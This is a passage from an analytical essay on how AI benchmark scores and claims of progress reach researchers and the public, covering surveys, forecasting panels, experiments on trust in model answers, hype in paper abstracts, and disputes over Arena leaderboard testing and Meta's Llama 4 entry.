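| Pleasure or suffering | 11% | 6% | 21% | 47% |
| Free will | 10% | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| Self-awareness | 8% | 11% | 14% | 31% |
| Emotions | 6% | 5% | 26% | 52% |

The survey defined intelligence as being able to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. Of the capacities it covered, this is the closest to what benchmarks are supposed to measure, and the only one that the public was clearly more likely than researchers to attribute to existing systems. If the researchers were right, many people outside the field were overestimating what AI could do in 2024. But similar shares of both groups, 88% of researchers and 86% of the public, expected AI to have intelligence by 2034.

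The public was more sceptical than the researchers about perception, motivation and the capacity for pleasure or suffering, and was more likely to answer "never" for all eight capacities. Some of this difference may come from how people interpret the words. An image-recognition researcher might say that a system that identifies objects in a photograph perceives the world, while someone else might think that perceiving requires a mind.

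The same survey also asked whether an AI system would need subjective experience to do each task on a list as well as a skilled human. For working as a therapist, 68% of the public and 43% of the researchers said that it would. Dreksler and colleagues coded "requires" as 1 and "does not require" as 2, so the researchers' higher average of 1.54, against 1.27 for the public, means that they were less likely to say therapy requires experience, not that they thought AI was better at it. The answers don't measure beliefs about ability, because people who say that therapy requires experience could believe either that AI already has it or that it never will.

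Neither sample represents its group perfectly. Only 6.2% of the invited researchers took part, and the public sample came from a website where people answer surveys for money. The answers are also two and a half years old.

### Forecasts from 2026

The most recent comparison comes from a panel that regularly forecasts AI progress. Its members include AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. In April and May 2026, they predicted when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

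The public members of this panel are mostly people who were especially engaged in earlier research, though the organisers weight their answers to match the population. They seem unusually keen on AI, since 42% expected it to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, compared with 17% in Pew's 2024 survey. The two surveys may have offered different answer options. Despite their apparent enthusiasm, the public members expected slower progress than the experts did.

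Panel members also rated the impact that AI would have by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, after models had improved. On the rating scale, 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The average rose by 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts, but only by 0.07 among the public, from 7.18 to 7.25. The public looks a little like Ben in the invented example, whose impressions stay the same whatever the evidence. But nobody knows how much the ratings should have changed, and AI's impact also depends on things like laws and prices.

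People outside the field who disagree with experts aren't necessarily wrong, because the experts may have been too cautious. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are some of the most famous problems in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported. A 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years is about 6% a year (1 − 0.4^(1/15)).

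The shorter-term forecasts were also low. In spring 2026, the public's median prediction for the longest software task that a model could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year was 3 hours, and the experts' was 3.4. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. Two examples are not enough to establish a pattern, but in both cases progress was faster than the experts expected. The public probably underestimated progress in these forecasts, whereas people who worry about hype usually think the public overestimates it.

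### Guessing one ability from another

Surveys rarely record how people came to hold their beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied one way that people form beliefs about language models. Online participants saw a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions covered 79 tasks from the benchmarks MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

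In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most people did not change their estimate. They evidently did not think that a good answer about a television comedy, for example, proved anything about arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues then looked for pairs that did change people's minds and deliberately overrepresented them in the 18,972 judgements they collected.

Researchers trained BERT to predict, from the text of two questions, whether seeing a model's answer to one would change a person's expectations for the other. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, which suggests that mistakes affect people more than successes do. People also seem to expect models to find the same things difficult as humans do. A right answer to an easy question about colours hardly affects their expectations for a hard chemistry question, but a wrong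 answer lowers them.

People may underestimate a language model if they judge it as they would a person. Someone who can't answer a simple question about colours probably can't do advanced chemistry, but a language model that fails at the first may succeed at the second. People can also overestimate a model. In one study, participants who saw Llama-2 correctly answer a question about the philosopher Hume's view of morality became more confident that it could tell which of two people had done something clearly wrong, but it answered that question incorrectly.

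To compare eight models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's actual performance:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here b is the person's belief that the model will answer correctly, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The weight α sets how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to distrust a right one. When α is 1, both mistakes count equally. When α is 99, the score suits someone who would use the model only if at least 99% sure that it will answer correctly. The researchers averaged the scores over many questions and divided by the highest possible average, so that a perfect match gets 1.

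With equal weights, GPT-4 did best at 0.569, and Alpaca, a small early model, did worst at 0.466. With α at 99, GPT-4 came last at 0.379 and Alpaca first at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence for this reversal is thin because the scores are close together, come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and rely on BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs.

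It seems more important that people would be about equally bad at predicting the mistakes of a weak model and a strong one. When α is that high, nearly all of the score depends on questions that the model gets wrong, so a score of about 0.38 means that people would, on average, put the chance of a correct answer to those questions at a little over 60%. This is true of all eight models.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

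People might judge an answer more accurately if they could see it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 American participants and three models: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Participants read a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

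The researchers measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a person had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, and the participants' rate was 59% to 60%. The rate for the models' internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers, was 75% to 78%. So the models contained useful information about their own reliability that was missing from their explanations.

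Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. This fits the "stochastic parrots" paper's explanation that people credit models with understanding because the models write fluently, although length is only part of fluency.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, but the choice of questions may have contributed to this. Steyvers and colleagues wanted a roughly even mix of questions on which the models were confident and unsure, so they included a larger share of difficult questions than a random sample would contain. GPT-3.5 got 55% of the selected questions right and PaLM 2 got 50%. Someone who knew how accurate these models usually were would have overestimated their accuracy on this set. The selection does not explain why participants found it so hard to tell right answers from wrong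 ones.

Participants were less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones better when the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. These results suggest that people will lower their confidence if given a clear reason, which is relevant to the premise that they do not discount claims from invalid benchmarks. But lower confidence did not lead participants to choose better answers themselves, probably because most of them didn't know the subject.

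*An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria* (Mitts, 2025) describes similar trust on tasks that need no special knowledge. Participants in a survey of 1,515 people answered questions about short videos, such as where an object ended up in a shell game, and then saw a model's answers. They often assumed the model was right when it was wrong, and some doubted their own judgement or thought of reasons the model might be correct. The main text gives no percentage for these reactions, and the questions were about videos, so the survey adds only a little to the evidence on language.

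In Pew's survey, two thirds of Americans were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. That is consistent with these experiments, since people can know that models make mistakes and still fail to recognise one. But none of the three experiments included NLP researchers for comparison, so they can't show that laypeople are worse at this than researchers, who might also struggle to spot a wrong answer outside their own subject.

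### From a SQuAD score to a headline

Participants in these experiments judged a model from its answers, but most people who heard about Alibaba's reading system in January 2018 had only news reports to judge it by. The Alibaba case is therefore a better example of how a benchmark score reaches the public.

Alibaba made a claim about reading comprehension based on its model's tiny lead over crowdworkers on one of SQuAD's two metrics. Fortune went further, claiming in a headline that a computer could now read better than "you", though the benchmark had compared the model only with crowdworkers.

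The findings of Vafa and colleagues suggest why the headline might mislead people. You would expect someone who reads better than you to be able to summarise a newspaper article or explain a joke in it. A reader who made the same assumption about Alibaba's system would credit it with abilities that SQuAD does not test. But readers may instead have dismissed the headline as an exaggeration or forgotten it by the next day.

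The same headline might also have less influence today, because readers can try a new chatbot themselves. However, the experiments show that trying a model is an unreliable way to learn what it can do.

### Showing people a benchmark score

None of these experiments showed participants a benchmark score and measured what they concluded from it. Vafa and colleagues took their questions from benchmarks but showed participants single answers. The surveys didn't ask about benchmarks. There is good evidence that people misjudge language models, but the claim that benchmark scores mislead them, and do so more than they mislead practitioners, remains largely untested.

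Some benchmark makers already consider laypeople. In *AILUMINATE*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) present a test of how chatbots respond to prompts meant to elicit dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable content. The test grades each system on a five-step scale from "Poor" to "Excellent", and they say these grades give "actionable insights to non-experts". They also warn that no evaluation can guarantee safety. People who see only the word "Excellent" might well conclude that a chatbot is safe, and a simple survey could check whether they do.

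A similar experiment could use the 2018 score. One group would read Fortune's headline, another would read a plain description, such as "the system found the answer in a short paragraph about as often as paid online workers did", and a third would read neither. All three would then estimate how often the system could do various tasks, only some of which SQuAD tests. If only the headline raised estimates for the untested tasks, that would show that its wording had misled people. If both raised them, the problem would lie in how people generalise from a score.

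Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups takes about 400 people in each. Vafa and colleagues paid participants $2.50 for a survey that typically took 12 minutes, so three groups of that size would cost about $3,000 at the same rate. To find out whether the effect is stronger outside the field, the experimenters would also have to recruit several hundred NLP researchers. That would be harder, since the 2023 survey ended up with only 46 practitioners.

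## Why strong claims are rewarded

The fifth premise in the case for disconnection is that incentives keep impressions of progress out of line with the evidence. For this to be true, strong claims must bring rewards, people must make them partly for those rewards, and corrections must fail to undo the effect. Rewards alone don't establish the motive, since a bold paper might attract readers even if its author wrote it out of sincere enthusiasm.

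Rewards for strong claims can also distort what readers see even when no author is seeking those rewards. Suppose one in five announcements overclaims, and each of these gets three times as many readers as each of the others. Then 43% of the announcements people read are overclaims (0.2 × 3 / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8)), although 80% of the authors were careful.

### Social and academic capital

Subramonian and colleagues write that claims of progress "shape the social and academic capital of NLP". They don't define the phrase, but sociologists call a resource "capital" if people can use it to gain more. Academic capital includes publications, jobs and reputation, and social capital includes contacts and trust. A researcher who announces a breakthrough may get invitations and collaborators, which make the next paper easier to write.

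The phrase refers to the capital of the whole field, which also benefits from looking successful because success attracts students and funders. Subramonian and colleagues add that widely used benchmarks influence which research gets funded and where companies deploy NLP systems.

An exaggerated paper benefits its authors, while any damage to the field's credibility affects everyone who works in it. Each researcher may therefore have a reason to exaggerate, even though all of them would be better off if nobody did. This is a plausible account of how overclaiming could persist among honest people, but Subramonian and colleagues mention capital only in passing and did not test whether claims of progress produce it.

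### Beating the state of the art

The most familiar academic incentive is the expectation that a new method should beat the best existing score. The researchers who called benchmark gains "self-justifying to reviewers" were describing this expectation. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the main NLP conferences, now lists failure to surpass the state of the art among the common but poor reasons for rejecting a paper. According to its reviewer guidelines, state-of-the-art results are neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution, since a paper might instead make a method more efficient, fairer or easier to interpret. The organisers presumably saw this reason often enough to object to it, but the warning doesn't show how common it was or whether it has become rarer.

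The expectation that papers report improvements can make progress look greater than it is, even if every paper is accurate. Suppose 20 teams each try an idea that makes no difference, and chance moves their scores up or down with a standard deviation of one point. About ten teams will see an improvement, averaging 0.8 of a point. If only those ten publish, the literature will contain ten accurately reported gains that are due only to chance.

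But a reviewer who insists on a higher score is asking for a better result, not stronger language. There is now some evidence on whether strong language itself is rewarded.

### Who rewards a bold abstract?

Researchers with better results can justifiably make stronger claims, so counting confident words can't show whether the wording itself helps a paper do well. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, tried to separate a paper's wording from its content. They sampled 8,485 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and used a language model to extract each paper's methods, experiments and results.

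A language model used this material to write 30 new abstracts per paper, each in a different persona. The personas included a sleep-deprived PhD student, an overly cautious statistician and several famous researchers. GPT-4o then compared the real abstract with each of the 30 and chose the one of each pair that made stronger claims. All 31 abstracts describe the same work, so the comparison doesn't favor papers with more impressive results.

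Qiu and colleagues converted these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise contests. Each abstract or persona has a strength π, and

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The rhetorical score is the logarithm of π. If one abstract scores a unit higher than another, the model predicts that GPT-4o will judge it the stronger 73% of the time. Scores for real abstracts ranged from −4.7 to 4.5. As a check, 42 people with computer science degrees judged 69 of the pairs, and their majority verdict matched GPT-4o's in 88% of them.

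An extra unit of rhetorical strength was associated with about 24 more citations and three more media posts, after adjusting for reviewers' scores, subfield and year. By comparison, an extra point from the reviewers was associated with about 89 more citations. Rhetorical strength was almost uncorrelated with the reviewers' scores (−0.015).

Bold framing appears to bring papers more attention, but not better review scores. This makes sense, since many readers see only the abstract, while reviewers have to read the paper. Bowman thought that peer review already limited overclaiming, but reviewers in this sample did not give lower scores to papers with strongly worded abstracts.

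The citation result may not be causal. Qiu and colleagues did not adjust for how well known the authors were, and people at famous laboratories might both write more boldly and get more citations whatever they write. The estimate also seems far too large to reflect wording alone. Among papers from 2024 and 2025, the boldest tenth scored 6.7 units higher than the most cautious tenth. At 24.5 citations per unit, that difference would amount to about 160 citations.

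Qiu and colleagues also tried three simpler measures. The units differ, so only the signs and the rough precision are comparable between rows.

| Measure of the abstract | Citations per unit (standard error) | Media posts per unit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Rhetorical score, from comparisons with the 30 personas | +24.5 (6.4) | +3.2 (0.5) |
| Overclaiming, as a language model rated it from 1 to 10 against the paper's methods and results | −26.1 (13.2) | +0.7 (1.0) |
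| Share of promotional words | +20.0 (10.2) | +0.6 (0.8) |
| Certainty of the sentences | +59.6 (77.0) | −12.7 (5.8) |

The second row is some evidence against the fifth premise. It is the only direct measure of whether an abstract claims more than the results support, and papers that scored higher on it got fewer citations. The rating is crude, since most papers received a 2 or a 3, and the association is only just statistically significant. But bold framing is different from overclaiming. An author can stress the importance of a problem and the breadth of a method without saying anything false, and readers may reward that while ignoring or even punishing unsupported claims.

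### More sensational abstracts

If bold wording is rewarded, researchers should use more of it over time. In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) counted words that stress importance, novelty, scale and similar qualities in the abstracts of NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, or from about 1.7 to 2.5 such words in a 150-word abstract. It rose more slowly in papers outside machine learning on the preprint server arXiv.

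Counting words can't show whether a method is novel or only described as novel. Qiu and colleagues compared abstracts describing the same work and found a different pattern. Rhetorical strength fell slightly from 2018 to 2022, when the field was growing quickly and authors faced more competition for readers' attention, then rose sharply after 2023.

They attribute most of that rise to AI writing tools. They sorted the abstracts from 2024 and 2025 into ten groups by rhetorical score and estimated that 9% of the text in the most cautious group came from language models, compared with 21% in the boldest. The detection method did not seem to misclassify bold human writing as AI text, because its estimates for abstracts from 2017 to 2023 were below 1% in every group. The experiment with personas also suggests that language models tend to write boldly. Although the instructions were to write abstracts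 that were "not too promotional", two thirds of the personas produced bolder text than the human authors had.

Some authors may have asked a chatbot to improve their English and accepted what it wrote, which weakens the idea that people exaggerate more because exaggeration pays. Incentives could still matter, since authors have little reason to tone down a draft that makes their work sound important. Chatbot use also can't explain why some abstracts were much bolder than others before 2023.

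Benchmarks don't seem to be the main cause either. In *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025) counted uses of 139 "hype" terms, such as "innovative" and "outstanding", in 17 million papers published since 2000. Use of these terms rose in all 23 fields studied, and rose faster after 2023. The fields include philosophy, history and art, where researchers don't compete on leaderboards. Researchers in all 23 fields do compete for readers and have access to chatbots.

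### The best of 27 variants

Companies compete for customers and investors as well as readers, and they can use a leaderboard rank to make a simple claim. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The Bradley–Terry statistical model turns the votes into scores. A 100-point lead means that visitors can be expected to prefer the higher-ranked model about 64% of the time.

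In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that developers could privately test several variants of a model and publish a score only for the one they released. In the three months leading up to the release of Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants and Google tested ten. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

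Testing many variants raises the winner's score even if all of them are equally good. Let β be their true score. Each measured score is β + ε, where ε is luck, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the developer keeps the highest of n scores, the expected result is

β + c(n) × σ

where c(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 variants c(n) is almost exactly 2, so the winner scores about two standard deviations of noise above its true level.

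For a model that wins about half its contests against opponents with well-established scores, σ is roughly 347/√v points after v votes. That gives 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

| Equally good variants tested | c(n) | Expected gain from luck, 1,000 votes each | Expected gain from luck, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
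| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

A 22-point gain is a tiny difference in quality, since it means visitors prefer the model 53% of the time instead of 50%. But it can move a model up several places where scores are close. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

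The same arithmetic applies to a researcher who trains a system ten times from different random starting points and reports the best run. The researcher doesn't have to falsify anything and may not even think of this as selection.

### The operators' reply

Arena disputed much of the paper. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as its systems had room for. It also pointed out that the two identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. That doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who picks the higher of two scores takes advantage of this kind of error.

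The sharpest disagreement was about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation in which testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points for only ten. Arena estimated 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table. The operators explain in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation combined luck with real differences between variants. Choosing a variant that is really better does not mislead anyone, and benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find it.

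Both estimates can be roughly right. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 11. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 11²) ≈ 23, so the winner should score about 46 points above the average variant. About 20²/(20² + 11²), or 77%, of this lead is real, so about 35 points come from a better model and 11 from luck.

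Even the 35 points are an improvement only in what Arena measures. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions resembling those on Arena. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that the result might not carry over to human voters, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model. That is a fair criticism of the number, but the experiment still illustrates how a developer could improve on one test without improving much in general.

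Arena also argued that the luck disappears as new votes arrive. How quickly it disappears depends on whether the old votes are kept. If a variant won its private test with 1,000 votes and 22 points of luck, and then receives 2,000 new votes, pooling all the votes leaves about 7 points of luck. Discarding the test votes would leave none.

Singh and several of the paper's other authors work at Cohere, whose models compete with the ones they criticise. They disclose this and say the study grew out of their experience of submitting models. Arena also had a reputation to defend. The calculation above doesn't depend on trusting either side.

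### What the Arena case says about motives

Private testing shows that companies put effort into their Arena scores, but it doesn't show why. Some of this testing is ordinary product development, because a company with several candidate models has to choose one. Testing also lets developers see what real users ask. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

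The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered is better evidence that the company wanted to look good. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta released a different version for download. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

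The exposure was also quick and embarrassing. Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests for anyone to inspect, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and tightened its rules. A company considering the same tactic must now weigh a few weeks of good publicity against the risk of a scandal, and nobody has measured which is larger. It is also unclear how much money a high score brings in, since the companies Hardy and colleagues interviewed did not deploy models based on benchmarks alone.

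Arena has since changed some of its practices. Under *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy as of October 2026, the score of a model tested before release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and Arena publicly lists the models that have left the contest. If a developer gets early publicity for a model's score, the released model must be identical to the tested one. But developers may still test multiple variants, with no stated maximum, and the scores of the variants they abandon stay private.

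Arena has also become a business. Its paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). Its customers include the laboratories whose models it ranks (杨, 2026, *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资*). In October investors valued it at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). There is no evidence that paying customers get better scores, and Arena would lose much of its value if people stopped trusting its rankings. But it now has a financial reason to keep the large laboratories happy, which it did not have as a university project.

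### The Benchmark Trap

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) attribute the problem more to how power is distributed than to anyone's bad behaviour. They argue that when a benchmark becomes a standard, the developers who top it win prestige, citations and trust. As competing gets more expensive, these rewards increasingly go to well-funded companies. These companies also help decide which benchmarks matter, and smaller groups have to compete on those benchmarks or risk having their work ignored.

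Branford and Kraft describe the results using four of the "faces of oppression" identified by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young:

- Exploitation: researchers everywhere work to improve a few scores, and large companies are best placed to profit from the improvements.
- Marginalisation: people without much computing power, or who work on languages that the popular benchmarks leave out, get little recognition.
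- Powerlessness: users have to take scores on trust, and most researchers have little say over which ones count.
- Cultural imperialism: benchmarks made mostly by elite Western institutions present one view of a good answer as neutral.

Branford and Kraft apply the philosopher Maeve McKeown's distinction between three kinds of structural injustice. An injustice is "pure" if it results from many people acting acceptably and no one could have prevented it, "avoidable" if powerful agents could change the structure but fail to, and "deliberate" if they maintain it for their own gain. Branford and Kraft classify benchmarking as avoidable because most people involved mean well but the leading companies could change how it works.

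Another example, besides Llama 4, is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems made by Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for its creation and then used it in December 2024 to advertise its o3 model. The two organisations had agreed to keep the funding secret until then, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders therefore had no good way to rule out that o3's score was wrong, though this does not show that it was.

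The argument is conceptual and contains no new data, so its empirical steps need evidence from elsewhere, which exists for some of them. Singh and colleagues found that proprietary models received 61% of the data from Arena's contests, while 41 fully open-source models together received 9%. The privately tested variants came mostly from a few large companies.

Other steps in Branford and Kraft's argument are weaker. They say that many benchmarks are "largely useless" for lack of evidence that they are valid, but the review they cite, by Bean and colleagues, counted only what benchmark papers reported. They also say that many prominent benchmarks mislead the public into thinking that AI is becoming more human-like, though nobody has tested this. They infer that overselling has economic and political motives because the people making the claims profit from them, but people who build a technology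 may also believe in it.

Leaderboards can also help outsiders. Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that Arena had announced the arrival of the Chinese developer DeepSeek before the company became famous. A small laboratory has no cheaper way to prove that its model is strong than a public test, and without one, buyers would probably rely more on the names they already know. Until someone compares how often newcomers gain recognition in areas of AI with and without a dominant benchmark, it is hard to say whether benchmarks entrench large companies or merely reflect the advantage that their money gives them.

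### Shared tests as a check on exaggeration

Exaggerated claims are older than benchmarks. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences, chosen by the organisers, into English. It used a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, predicted that machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years. In 1966, a committee advising the American government found no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and funding collapsed.

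The committee's chairman, John Pierce, was a research director at Bell Labs. In 1969 he criticized speech recognition research in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He wrote that most people in the field behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He said they built elaborate systems and spent a lot of money without learning anything definite, so the work was "an experience, not an experiment". He also accused the field of attracting money through glamour and deceit.

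When DARPA expanded its funding of speech recognition in the 1980s, it wanted to guard against a repeat of this. It made the teams it funded compete under the Common Task Framework, with the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) as the independent scorer. Teams could no longer choose their own examples, and funders could see whether the error rate was falling. The linguist Mark Liberman describes shared testing as a way to protect funders from the glamour and deceit that Pierce complained about.

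So benchmarks spread partly as a remedy for overclaiming. The later success of speech recognition doesn't prove that the remedy worked, since computers and methods improved at the same time. But recent disputes over benchmarks suggest that it can work by letting outsiders check claims, which they couldn't do with a private demonstration. Because Microsoft had released its data, two groups could show that its claim of human parity in translation was too broad. Full Fact could challenge Alibaba's claim about reading because anyone could look up what SQuAD contains.

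Benchmarks also make some exaggerations possible. Alibaba could hardly have announced that its system had passed the human score if no such score had been published. A precise number can make a claim sound authoritative when it would otherwise sound like ordinary advertising, and the correction may reach fewer people than the headline did. Overclaiming would still probably be worse without shared tests. Hype has spread to fields without leaderboards, which suggests that competition for attention would continue, and critics would have less evidence to use.

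In the 1980s, a neutral agency ran the tests on new data and reported every participant's results. NIST barred participants in its later evaluations of translation systems from advertising their rank. Today, developers often run the tests themselves and choose which scores to publish. Much of the current criticism is about the loss of these safeguards rather than the use of shared tests.

### Proposed remedies

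Some proposals would change what academics reward. The ACL Rolling Review guidelines could help authors whose methods are useful but don't set records, and would reduce the bias from publishing only winners, but they would do little about wording. Qiu and colleagues suggest training reviewers to separate style from substance and giving them a measure of how strongly a paper is worded. But in their data, reviewers already ignored the style of abstracts, and it was readers who rewarded strong wording after publication. Reviewers could make a difference only by requiring authors to tone down claims that the results don't support. Software that compares claims with a paper's evidence, like that of James and colleagues, would be more useful for this than a score for boldness, which would also penalise justified confidence.

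Rangarajan and Krishnan propose seven standards for NeurIPS, including a limit on new acronyms, a readability threshold and a summary in plain language. Most are meant to make papers easier to read and would affect exaggeration only indirectly. The plain-language summary might help journalists, or researchers might use it as another place to advertise their work.

Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena permanently publish the score of every variant and limit private tests, for example to three at a time. They also want Arena to show models to voters more evenly, retire open and proprietary models at equal rates, and list every model it removes. Arena has adopted these recommendations. Publishing every score would do the most to expose selection, because readers could see that a model was the best of 27, but it might also discourage companies from testing early versions. Ranking released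 models only on votes cast after their release would remove the luck without restricting tests, but developers could still tailor a model to Arena's voters.

Branford and Kraft want more fundamental change, in which users, affected communities and outside experts help decide what to measure, tests are designed for particular places and purposes, and regulators provide the forums. Such tests would probably be more valid for each purpose, which is also why companies build their own. But many local tests are harder to compare than one shared test, and a developer could pick the most flattering. Unless someone independent ran the tests and published every result, the field would lose part of the protection that DARPA wanted.
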